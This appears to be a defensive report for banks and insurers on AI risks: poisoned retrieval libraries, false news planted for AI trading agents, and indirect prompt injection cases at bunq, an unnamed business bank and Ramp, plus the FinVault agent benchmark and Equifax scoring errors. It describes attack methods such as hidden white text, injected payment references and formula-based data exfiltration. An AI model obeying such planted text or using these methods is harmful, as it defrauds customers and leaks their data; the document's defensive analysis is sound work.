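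In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstate the risk to real systems, because these systems cut documents into short pieces before storing them, which can split the planted text, and because users rarely phrase a question as the attacker expected. In their test on questions about Harry Potter, with pieces of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), an earlier attack called AuthChain succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording the questions cut the success of earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%. Hu's team then trained a model to write planted text that withstands both splitting and rewording. This text succeeded 88% of the time and lost 7% when the questions were reworded, so a lender should not rely on document splitting for protection.

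In one of Hu's demonstrations, a system correctly answered a question about a telephone number before the attack, but afterwards gave a number the attacker had chosen. A bank customer who asked for the fraud hotline could likewise be given a fraudster's number. This was a laboratory demonstration, but public search assistants have repeated false information from web pages even without a deliberate attack. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, mention that Google Search's AI summaries suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable pages in the index. A bank cannot control what such an assistant retrieves about it, but it can regularly search for its own contact details and report false ones.

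### Controlling who can add documents

A planted document can do harm only if it enters the library, so write permissions are the first thing to fix. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists, among the main layers of defence, controls on where documents come from and authorisation rules for individual pieces of knowledge. For the lender, this could mean that only the credit policy team can publish lending rules, a second person approves each change, and each new version replaces the old one in the index. The assistant should answer questions about lending limits only from this approved collection. If it also needs emails or web pages, they should be kept in a separate collection that it cannot use for those questions.

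These controls protect the lender from the false memo unless the attacker is an insider, takes over an employee's account or gets a false document past the approver. Internal permissions don't cover the outside pages that the motor insurer's parts library copies. The insurer can compare each new price with the previous one and hold back large changes, but a series of small changes could still get through.

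Some assistants also save notes from one conversation and read them in later ones. The survey lists this memory as a place where an attacker can plant false content that persists across sessions. When an assistant saves something from an email, the sender has in effect written to that memory. Firms should give memory the same permissions as any other collection and should not let it supply payment details or contact numbers. They should also record which documents the model read for each answer, because they can't trace a bad answer to its source without that record.

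### Answering from each document separately

A standard RAG system gives the model all the fetched passages at once, so one false passage can affect how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this by dividing the passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage, and having the model answer the question from each group alone. It then extracts the keywords from every answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so a planted passage that repeats "55%" a hundred times adds only one to the count. The model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again.

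A second version combines the answers word by word. For each group, the model gives every possible next word a probability between 0 and 1, and the system combines these probabilities before choosing a word. If it averages over ten groups, one false passage can move the average for any word by at most 0.1.

Because these limits hold whatever the planted passage contains, Xiang's team can prove results about attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a given question, the system has τ-robustness if

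M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every r′ in R′

Here, a is the correct answer and M scores the quality of a response. R′ is the set of all responses the system could give when the attacker writes k′ of the k fetched passages and places them anywhere in the ranking. If M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no attack of that size can make the system answer wrongly, even if the attacker knows the defence in full.

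On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It guaranteed a correct answer for 38% of questions, while the ordinary system guaranteed none. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%. The researchers focused on one planted passage among ten. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all now superseded, but the counting argument does not depend on the model.

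The guarantee requires more useful genuine passages than planted ones, and a policy library may not have them. In the lender's example, RobustRAG would receive 40% from two documents and 55% from the memo, so 40% would win. If the attacker planted a second memo, the three fetched documents would be the two memos and the mortgage policy, and the false limit would win by two to one. A firm usually states a rule in one authoritative place, which is good practice but gives RobustRAG few genuine passages to count. The method suits questions that many independent documents answer, such as what happened at a public company. It also requires more computation, since ten passages in separate groups need ten answers before the final one.

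Later work keeps the idea but changes how the system combines the evidence. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several subsets of three texts from the eight it fetches, then merges their embeddings. In its default test, one of the eight texts is again planted (20%, rounded down). *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes AstuteRAG, which compares the documents with the model's existing knowledge and resolves the conflicts. That could catch a false claim about a well-known fact, but a general model has no information about a lender's internal limits or this morning's events.

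### News feeds, where anyone can write

Write permissions don't help when the source is public. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) cites the case as the precedent for information injection and measures how AI trading agents react to false statements planted in the news they read.

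Their agent reads a stock's recent prices, technical indicators and news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. Most tests used GPT-4o mini. The researchers added a false item to the news and counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The attacker can post in public but has no access to the agent. The whole study collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In 150 control runs without a false item, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

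| What the researchers added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false event, such as the arrest of a chief executive | 79% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A claim that market sentiment had changed | 51% |
| All five kinds of false information | 62% |
| Prompt injection | 14% |

Instructions to abandon the trading policy mostly failed because they conflicted with the agent's task. A false report succeeded more often because the agent's task was to react to news, so it could follow its policy perfectly and still make the trade the attacker wanted.

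The comparison needs two corrections. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that the agent did not have, and excluding them raises the prompt injection rate from 14% to 16%. The items with selected indicators also contained an instruction to rely on those indicators alone, and excluding them raises the false information rate to 64%. With both corrections, the false information rate is still about four times the prompt injection rate. The injected instructions were standard ones that had not been tuned to this agent, so prompt injection could succeed more often than 14% of the time.

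The attacks' success depended heavily on what the agent was about to do. The false indicator panel worked 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held the stock, but 12% when its real indicators already favoured buying. The average success rate by stock ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Two false events, the arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition.

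In a separate set of 990 runs, false regulatory news succeeded 67% of the time and vague claims about market mood 26%. When these attacks worked, the agent moved in exactly the intended direction 87% of the time. In most of the other successful attacks, the agent cancelled a planned purchase when the attacker wanted it to sell.

### The effect of credibility cues

Wang and Saxena then varied the presentation of the same false claim. The report of the arrest succeeded every time when it both named a source and sounded urgent, but never when either element was missing. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. False news about one company changed the agent's decision on another only 7% of the time.

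The 0% result comes from a small test, with one stock for each claim and five repetitions per wording. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of AI forecasters by Lu and Zhang (2026), in which planted articles had the same effect regardless of the publisher named. Credibility cues clearly affected the agent in the small test, but a firm should measure their effect on its own system before relying on them.

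The false item succeeded in every run, even with 240 other headlines in the feed. Those headlines were artificial and about the wider economy, so the test did not include the most useful competing evidence, a genuine report that the executive was still at work.

### Results by model and by pipeline layout

Larger models resisted some attacks better. Wang and Saxena replayed five of the strongest attacks on five stocks. GPT-4o mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 44% and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, in 45%. The false indicators and the apparent agreement between sources never misled GPT-4o, probably because both contradicted the real indicators in its input. The false events, which nothing in its input contradicted, still misled it in 93% of cases. They misled GPT-5 in 43% of cases, but the false indicators misled it in 60%.

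In most of the study, the researchers labelled the false item as adversarial, which made the test easier for the models. They also ran twelve of the strongest false events on three stocks with and without the label:

| Model | Success with the label | Success as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

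A firm that tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with labelled attacks would have concluded that it was immune. Real attackers do not label their posts, so a test should make false items in the feed look exactly like genuine ones.

Trading systems often divide the work among several agents. The researchers compared the single agent with three layouts, each ending with the same trader. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts look at fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds before the trader decides. These tests covered eight stocks and one example of each kind of attack.

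| Layout | False event | False indicators | Apparent agreement of sources | Average of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% | 88% | 88% | 75% |
| Chain | 12% | 28% | 53% | 28% |
| Star | 12% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Debate | 100% | 78% | 88% | 74% |

The star design compares the false report with other evidence before giving the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the report to one another until it looks like a consensus, so the trader gets no such protection. The false story appeared in an analyst's or evaluator's output in every run, even in the star, so the protection came from what the trader did with the story. These results assume honest agents and don't cover a pipeline in which an attacker has compromised one role.

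Without an attack, the star made the same decision as the single agent on all eight stocks, which suggests that it did not succeed merely by trading less. However, only one of those decisions was a trade, and the comparison did not test whether the star would also ignore a true report of an arrest. A system that ignored true reports as well would be safer from false news but slower to react to real losses.

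### How far the simulated agent speaks for deployed ones

Retail trading most closely resembles the experiment. Robinhood lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services. Wang and Saxena chose a cheap, fast model because a retail customer may run an agent on many stocks every day and news loses its value within minutes. Large institutions resemble the experiment less, since several of the biggest still leave the last step to people.

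The simulation also gave the attacker some help. Every false post reached the agent, whereas a real feed might remove it or rank it too low to be seen. The main agent is about 130 lines of code around an older model, with no second source to consult and no outside limit on its orders. The main results are conservative in one respect, because the researchers tested a fixed set of unoptimised attacks, but they compared vendors using attacks they already knew to be strong. In a different set-up, a simulation of Bitcoin trading, a 2026 attack called AutoRedTrader succeeded only 27% of the time, even though it refines its false news using the victim's responses, as Wang and Saxena describe.

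Even when an attacker triggers a trade, the market determines whether the account loses money. In a simulated account with $20,000 to spend, each false report that pushed the agent to buy led to about $16,000 of purchases. Over two months, a campaign of false bad news cost the account $309 on average, but a campaign of false good news left it $1,309 better off because prices happened to rise. To profit, the attacker also needs money and a trading account, and gains more if many agents read the same post and trade at once. Nobody has measured how many agents would have to trade at once to move a price.

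The 62% is therefore not a forecast for any particular broker. The more general finding is that an agent that cannot confirm a report will often act on a false one. This applies equally to a lender whose software cuts a company's credit line after bad news.

### Why reading the text cannot separate true from false

A firm might try to filter out false reports before the agent reads them. But a genuine report of an arrest and a false one can use exactly the same words. A filter that sees only the text must then block both or pass both, because the text can't establish whether the arrest happened.

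Removing urgent reports with named sources would have stopped the attack on the simulated agent, but it would also have removed genuine breaking news, which is urgent and names its sources too. For example, a feed might carry 200 genuine reports of arrests, resignations and investigations in a year, and five false ones written in the same form. A filter that relies on form and blocks four of the false reports will also block about 160 genuine ones.

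The argument applies only to false texts that resemble genuine ones, and filters still catch clumsy attacks. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for planted documents in their biomedical dataset. It caught between 86% and 100% of the documents produced by three older methods, which leave garbled strings in the text, and raised no false alarms. It caught only 2.6% of the fluent documents that MIRAGE produced. Rewriting every fetched document before the model read it reduced MIRAGE's success rate only from 78% to 74%, because a faithful rewrite preserves the false claim.

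Vendors of such filters should report both how many attacks still succeed and how much genuine news the filter blocks. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences when each is set to block the same share of genuine news, since a filter can always stop more attacks by blocking more of everything.

### Checking the source and comparing outlets

Source authentication confirms where a report came from. For instance, before acting on a claim about a company's results, an agent could require a matching entry in EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. This would stop an attacker who can only post on social media, but it would also reject genuine reports that appear before the filing. Nor does authentication show that a source is right or still controls its account. The false tweet of 2013 came from the Associated Press's own account, so checking the account would not have caught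 it.

A second outlet with its own information could have exposed that tweet. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a false story into each of two outlets. If the outlets work independently, the chance that both carry it is 0.25%. If the second outlet copies the first one's stories half of the time, the chance rises to 2.6%, about ten times as high. Counting sources within one feed is an even weaker check, because the attacker can write all of them. The false items that claimed agreement between several sources fooled the single agent 62% of the time. A firm should therefore find out where each outlet gets its news before treating two outlets as separate confirmation.

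Wang and Saxena have not tested comparison across independent feeds, and their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that both verified the origin of a news item and checked it against other outlets. The main drawback of such comparison is delay. News may lose its value to a trader who waits ten minutes for confirmation, so a cap on any trade that rests on one unconfirmed report may suit trading better. A lender reviewing a credit line, or an insurer reviewing a policy, usually has time to wait an hour for a second source or telephone the company.

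## Handling text that may carry hidden instructions

A planted document misleads a model with a false statement, whereas a prompt injection gives it an instruction. Banks and insurers are at risk from injection wherever a language model reads text written by a stranger.

### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

Older software keeps commands and data apart. When a bank's program looks up a customer called Smith, it uses a database command the programmer wrote in advance and sends the name separately, as a value. If someone registers under a name that looks like a command, a correctly written program still treats it as a name.

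A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the operator's rules, the user's question and any fetched records as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts a reply from all of them. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's rules priority. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model follows its training on priority for most inputs, while the database keeps instructions separate from data for all of them. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for financial firms, draws the same contrast with Java and SQL in its AI governance framework.

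"Please send the payment to our new account" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email, and it is also an instruction. Whether an assistant should follow it depends on who wrote it and what that person is authorized to decide, and the model can't reliably determine either from the wording.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model. For example, a loan applicant might try to persuade a lending agent to skip an income check. FINOS also mentions the parcel company DPD's chatbot, which gave offensive and sarcastic replies when prompted in unexpected ways. In indirect injection, the model reads the attacker's text while working for someone else, so it acts with that person's permissions, such as a customer's access to an account. That person sees only their own ordinary question and the answer.

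### Fields that outsiders can fill

Many fields that a bank or insurer passes to a model contain text from outside the firm, even when the firm's own systems deliver it. The last column lists possible consequences, which depend on what the component can do.

| Field | Who can write in it | What an injected instruction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the customer a cent | Make the bank's assistant show a false message |
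| Merchant name | Any business that takes card payments | Make a spending summary leave out or mislabel a payment |
| Free text on a claim form | The policyholder | Make a triage model treat the claim as already checked |
| Invoice or repair estimate | The supplier or garage, or anyone who alters the file on its way | Change the payee or the amount |
| Email and attachments | Anyone | Start a change of address or forward customer data |
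| Market report or dataset | The publisher, or anyone who can edit the file | Slant a summary or leak the analyst's own figures |
| Staff notes about a customer | Employees, who often copy the customer's words | Carry an outsider's text into an internal system |

The last row is easy to overlook because the notes look like the firm's own data. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems, like public chatbots, are vulnerable. It also describes attackers who embed instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that image-processing software has weaker defences. A PDF can contain white text on a white background, which a model reads but a clerk does not see. A firm mapping its inputs should therefore record who wrote the text as well as which system delivered it.

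### The two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq is a Dutch app-based bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a controlled attack on it by their security firm, Blue41. The tester transferred 0.02 euros to the target account and wrote the injected text in the description field. The attack required no malware, no access to the customer's phone and no further contact with the customer.

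The customer then asked the assistant for recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, including the tester's description, and passed them to the language model. The model followed the injected text and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again.

A message like this is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention real transactions. In bunq's promotional survey, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, 66% of users said they trust their bank's AI tools more than generic ones. The attack exploits that trust. An attacker with 10,000 account numbers could reach all of them for only 200 euros plus fees, although the bank might notice so many tiny transfers.

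bunq already had filters in place. They can catch a crude injection with high confidence, but the text that succeeded used none of the familiar phrases and resembled ordinary transaction data. It became harmful only when the model read it together with the customer's question and account records, so a filter that examined the description alone had little to find.

Blue41 discussed four changes with bunq: passing fewer transaction descriptions to the model, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the assistant's answers, and monitoring for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme say that bunq's changes fixed the flaw and that the two firms confirmed this together, but they do not say which of the four bunq adopted. bunq does not appear to have published its own account. Its press release about an upgrade of its assistant, Finn (bunq, 2025), appeared four months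 before the case study.

The evidence is one demonstration, reported by a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents. Vissers and Van hamme report no success rate or real victims. They have a commercial interest in claiming that filters are insufficient, but a second case supports the claim.

### A payment reference that became web code

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at an unnamed business bank. The bank's website treated the assistant's answers as web code instead of plain text. If an answer contained a script, the customer's browser ran it inside the logged-in session, where it could send requests to the bank in the customer's name. Multi-factor authentication was the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account. The testers used their own company's account and had the script read only the user's email address.

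The testers got the code into the assistant's answers in two ways. They hid white text in an invoice PDF, which took effect when the user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee. They also put instructions in the reference text of two one-cent transfers. The invoice test is the stronger evidence, because in the transfer test the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own question. They did this because they were wary of sending many suspicious payments through a live account.

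European payment references exclude the characters that web code needs, which normally makes this kind of attack very difficult. The rule didn't protect the assistant, because the model could restore the missing characters as it wrote its answer. Checking the original field works only if later software copies the text unchanged, and a language model may rewrite it.

The bank also had filters, which blocked some attempts. It fixed the flaw two days after the report by displaying the assistant's answers as plain text. If the bank does this for every answer, the browser won't run any script the model writes. The fix doesn't prevent a false message in ordinary words, like the one at bunq.

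### Ramp's spreadsheet assistant

Ramp, a US provider of corporate cards and expense software, offers an assistant that edits spreadsheets without asking for approval. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* is the original report on a flaw in the assistant. In the demonstration, a user opens a workbook with a confidential financial model, imports industry growth statistics from an outside source, and asks the assistant to compare the two. The imported sheet contains instructions in white text on a white background.

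The assistant follows the hidden instructions. It collects the confidential figures and inserts a formula that loads an image from the attacker's web address, with the figures attached to that address. The spreadsheet requests the image automatically, so the attacker's server receives the figures. This works even if the assistant has no permission to send messages, because it only needs permission to write formulas.

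PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and wrote twice more before Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. Ramp explained that the report had arrived while it was changing its disclosure programme, and said on 16 March that it had fixed the flaw. PromptArmor does not describe the fix. A customer of a vendor like Ramp could have been exposed without knowing it during the 25 days between the first report and Ramp's statement that the flaw was fixed.

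PromptArmor had found nearly the same flaw in Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant. That product did ask users to approve edits, but the approval window didn't show the harmful formula. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full formula whenever the formula could contact an outside server. Users can now make an informed decision, but only if they read and understand the formula.

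### FinVault's attacks on financial agents

These cases prove that attacks work, but not how often. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed against agents that carry out financial tasks. They built 31 simulated processes, such as loan approval and cross-border payments, with working databases that the agents could change. The processes contained 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations. Specialists designed attacks on each weakness using eight techniques, language models wrote variations, and security experts checked the resulting 856 attacks.

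An attack succeeds if, for some weakness v and some step t,

f_v(s_t, a_t, h_t) = 1

Here, s_t is the state of the databases and other business records, a_t is the agent's action, and h_t is the history of the interaction. The function f_v equals 1 when the action exploits the weakness, for example by approving a loan above the limit. The test therefore measures what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

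In one example, an agent refused to lend a customer 1.5 million yuan when the customer's income allowed only 225,000, because its instructions stated the limit. In another, an agent accepted a request presented as a software test and split a transfer of one million into ten smaller ones, which avoids large-transaction reporting.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques exploited |
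|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Only a quarter of the attacks are prompt injections in the narrow sense. The others use role play, gradual persuasion, false authority and similar methods. Success rates for the injections ranged from 5.6% to 51.4%, almost the same as the overall range. Every attack came as a user request, so the benchmark covers direct injection and provides little evidence about hidden text in an invoice. It also counts every success equally, whether the agent leaked one record or approved a large fraudulent loan.

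Yang's team says insurance is the weakest area for most models and suggests that claims work leaves more room for exceptions and urgent pleas than credit, which has numerical limits. But in the published figures, insurance was the weakest area for only three of the ten models, with success rates of 56% to 65%. Four others did worst on compliance and money-laundering checks.

Even those three figures may not describe insurance, because the paper's list of scenarios places automated claims review under credit and includes tasks such as supply-chain finance and debt collection under insurance. The results appear to use this grouping. For example, Qwen3-Max's 41.3% on credit matches 76 of the 184 credit attacks in the list, but no whole number of attacks out of the 200 implied by the main text gives that percentage. An insurer should test its own claims process and disregard the ranking by business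 area.

Newer versions have replaced these models, but a newer model is not necessarily safer in a particular process. *AI Insights* cautions that safeguards and tests rarely transfer fully from one model version to another. The flaw Positive Security found was in a live banking product in July 2026, six months after FinVault appeared.

### What each defence guarantees

The defences differ most in whether they work against new attacks. The guarantees in the table assume that the firm has implemented each defence correctly.

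| Defence | What it guarantees against a new attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming text | Nothing | It misses well-written attacks and stops genuine requests |
| Training the model to resist | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | Attackers look for the cases where training fails |
| Withholding unneeded fields | Withheld text cannot influence the model | Other fields can still carry instructions |
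| Least privilege | The component cannot exceed its permissions | It can misuse the permissions it has |
| Fixing the actions in advance | Outside text cannot choose an action | Outside text can still falsify a value |

A filter scores how likely each text is to be an attack and flags any text whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine text, as with filters for false news. Yang and colleagues tested three models designed to protect other models on 856 attacks and 107 genuine requests.

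| Guard model | Attacks detected | Genuine requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

If a bank's assistant received 10,000 genuine requests and 10 attacks a day, LLaMA Guard 4 would flag about 6 of the attacks and 2,990 of the genuine requests. Staff who reviewed every flag would open about 500 files for each attack they found. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged genuine requests at a higher rate than attacks.

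The comparison puts the two LLaMA guards at a disadvantage because they look for general categories of harmful content, such as non-violent crime. GPT-OSS-Safeguard used a policy written for financial risks and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more than three-quarters of the attacks. A filter built specifically for prompt injection might do better, but it would still have to recognise text written to look ordinary, which is how attacks got past bunq's filters.

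Training considerably reduces successful attacks. In FinVault, attacks that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 3.7% of the time against Claude-Haiku-4.5. Yang's team attributes the Claude models' low rates to a clearer separation between operator instructions and user input, and to the models' tendency to ask for clarification before acting on ambiguous requests. The team inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not test it separately.

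A low success rate for fixed attacks can still give a false sense of safety. Yang and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection by using stronger attacks that adapt to the defence. A firm should choose a model that resists attacks well, but design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the attacker.

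Withholding a field from the model guarantees that the model cannot follow instructions hidden in that field, with little loss of function. An assistant needs dates, amounts and spending categories to answer "How much did I spend on groceries?", but it doesn't need payment references, which outsiders can write. When a customer asks for a list of transactions, ordinary software can display the references directly from the database while the model writes only the sentence above the list. The customer sees the same information, and the model never reads the outsider's text. However, some functions are lost, such as asking the assistant to find a payment by its reference.

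Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. FinVault's cross-border payment scenario violates this principle. The agent could check sanctions lists, but its tool for sending money also included a setting that overrides a match, so an attacker only had to persuade the agent to use it. If the bank removes the setting and has the payment software refuse every transfer with an unresolved match, an attacker who persuades the agent still cannot get such a transfer through.

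The same reasoning applies to what a component can write. Blue41 advises firms not to let assistants freely generate links or request credentials. A bank's app could remove every link that is not on an approved list, which would limit where a phishing message can send the customer. The message could still include a fraudster's telephone number, so the app needs a similar rule for contact details.

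The strongest design fixes the actions before any model reads outside text. If a customer asks a bank's assistant to pay an attached invoice, for example, ordinary software starts a fixed procedure: extract the account number, amount and due date, show them to the customer, and pay after the customer confirms. The model that reads the invoice has no tools and can return only those three values in fixed formats. Hidden text can't make the assistant list transactions, add a second payment or email anyone, because the procedure contains no such steps.

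Hidden text can still make the model return the wrong account number, and a customer in a hurry may confirm it. The motor insurer's component likewise returns only an amount, but an instruction in a repair estimate could change 400 euros to 2,400. A fixed procedure therefore prevents unexpected actions, but the firm still has to verify the values the model returns.

### Customers who bring their own agents

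A bank can build these defences into its own assistant, but not into an agent that a customer gets elsewhere. That agent may read emails and retail websites before it logs in to the bank, and the bank can't see what it read. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that large US banks have detected outside agents in customers' accounts, usually using the customer's login details with permission. Some agents appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions. The bank often can't tell whether the customer directed an action.

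Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside AI agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Mills's account relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no figures for losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Mills does not attribute any of the agents' unexpected actions to prompt injection, though a manipulated agent would look much the same to the bank.

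Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. This prevents an agent from moving money through that connection, but a manipulated agent could still send the customer's balance to someone else. Read-only access offers no protection if the customer also gives the agent a password. The customer may also have given the agent a payment card.

Six banks, including NatWest, ING and Capital One, published a joint warning about shopping agents in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks worry that agents will enter card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want merchants and banks to know when an agent is involved in a transaction. The use of such agents is growing from a low level. At the British retailer John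 Lewis, they accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

The banks also want a record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). If a customer asked for shoes under 80 euros and the agent bought 400 euros of gift cards, the record would show the difference. The record is reliable only if it is made before the agent reads any outside text and the agent cannot change it. A bank would need the record before the payment to refuse the purchase, since afterwards it could only use the record to settle the dispute.

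Some new payment systems for agents include spending limits. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that has them, along with a way to revoke an agent's authority. Other systems let agents pay for online services without human approval. If the payment system enforces a limit of 200 euros a day and the agent can't raise it, the loss from a manipulated agent is at most 200 euros a day, whatever text it has read.

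### Whether firms can solve the problem

Mastercard is optimistic about security threats to AI agents, writing that "we also know how to stop them". It recommends removing malicious inputs, limiting an agent's access and auditing its activity afterwards. The 2026 cases partly support this view, because each firm fixed the reported flaw, one of them within two days. Banks also manage card fraud without eliminating it, and they could treat prompt injection as another source of losses to keep within limits.

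Positive Security, however, calls prompt injection an unsolved problem, and Blue41 writes that no single control solves it. The repairs don't contradict either claim, because each firm closed one known route. The problem remains as long as a model reads instructions and data in the same sequence and can't tell from a sentence's words whether its source has the authority to give instructions. Future models may be able to separate instructions from data, but no current model is guaranteed to.

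The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Although nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, a firm can make certain actions impossible even if the model follows one. For narrow tasks such as reading an invoice or explaining a balance, this usually keeps the possible damage small.

Hidden instructions are much harder to guard against when an agent has an open-ended task. If a customer asks an agent to "deal with my inbox", nobody can fix its actions in advance because they depend on what is in the emails. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that only advise, agents that carry out pre-approved types of transaction, agents that act within a policy under periodic review, and agents that manage money with no approval of individual transactions. Injected text can only distort the advice of the first kind, but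 it can make the last two kinds move money before anyone checks. A bank can let an inbox agent draft replies and prepare payments while the customer approves each one, but the customer then has to do much of the checking that the agent was supposed to save.

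## Finding where wrong outputs are accepted without a check

An attacker who makes a model return the wrong amount gains nothing until another system pays it out. Banks and insurers check data as it passes between systems, but many of those checks are designed to catch visible failures, such as a crash or an empty field. They can miss a manipulated output because it usually looks like any other.

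### Why ordinary checks pass a plausible value

Suppose the motor insurer's component reads 400 euros of damage as 2,400. The payment system has an error handler, which is code that runs when something breaks. If the component doesn't respond, the handler tries again, and if the amount is missing, it sends the claim to a person. Here the component responds with an amount, so the handler doesn't run.

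The payment system also checks the format of the amount, which must be a positive number in euros with two decimal places. Both 2,400 and 400 pass this check, and both are below the 2,500-euro limit. The system can't detect the error because it has no separate information about the damage.

Equifax, a large US credit bureau, resolved disputes about its data in much the same way, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. People dispute roughly 765,000 items a month. For most disputes about a debt, Equifax asks the lender that supplied the information, and the lender replies with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is correct or should be changed or deleted. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax applied the reply without reviewing it, even when it held documents that contradicted the lender. Its automated rules for catching illogical replies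 missed some of them. Equifax settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores

The order also covers an error that reached lenders directly. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores, and test code went into live use. The server began to calculate some date-dependent facts, such as whether a borrower had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models then applied their normal formulas to the wrong facts, so validating the models alone would not have revealed the error.

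The error lasted until 8 April according to the CFPB, or 6 April according to Equifax's consumer page *Credit Scores*. Equifax found in its own analysis that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Equifax said publicly that most scores had not shifted and that a changed score does not necessarily change a credit decision. The second point is true because many applicants are far from any cut-off, but the CFPB found that thousands of people may have received worse terms.

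A score of 690 is as valid as one of 700, so a lender's format checks had nothing to reject. The CFPB's account of the error does not mention any lender noticing it. A letter from Senator Warren's office to Equifax cites a press report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points. Even if every error went in the same direction, the bank's average applicant score would have moved by only 1.4 points. A bank that watched only the average would probably have attributed that to a slightly different mix of customers.

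### Recipients and suppliers the firm cannot see

Equifax also sold the incorrect data itself, including to insurers, so other companies' scores based on that data may have been wrong too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* (2024) gives Equifax's estimate that the scores of about 51,000 people in that state who applied for a loan or insurance shifted downward. A date error in a credit bureau's software could therefore raise the price of an insurance policy.

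The same thing happens inside a single firm. The motor insurer's component writes its amounts to a shared database for the payment system. A year later, the marketing team starts using them to decide who gets a renewal discount. The component's owner never hears about this, so when some amounts turn out to be wrong, nobody tells marketing. The database's access logs show such uses, which design documents rarely record.

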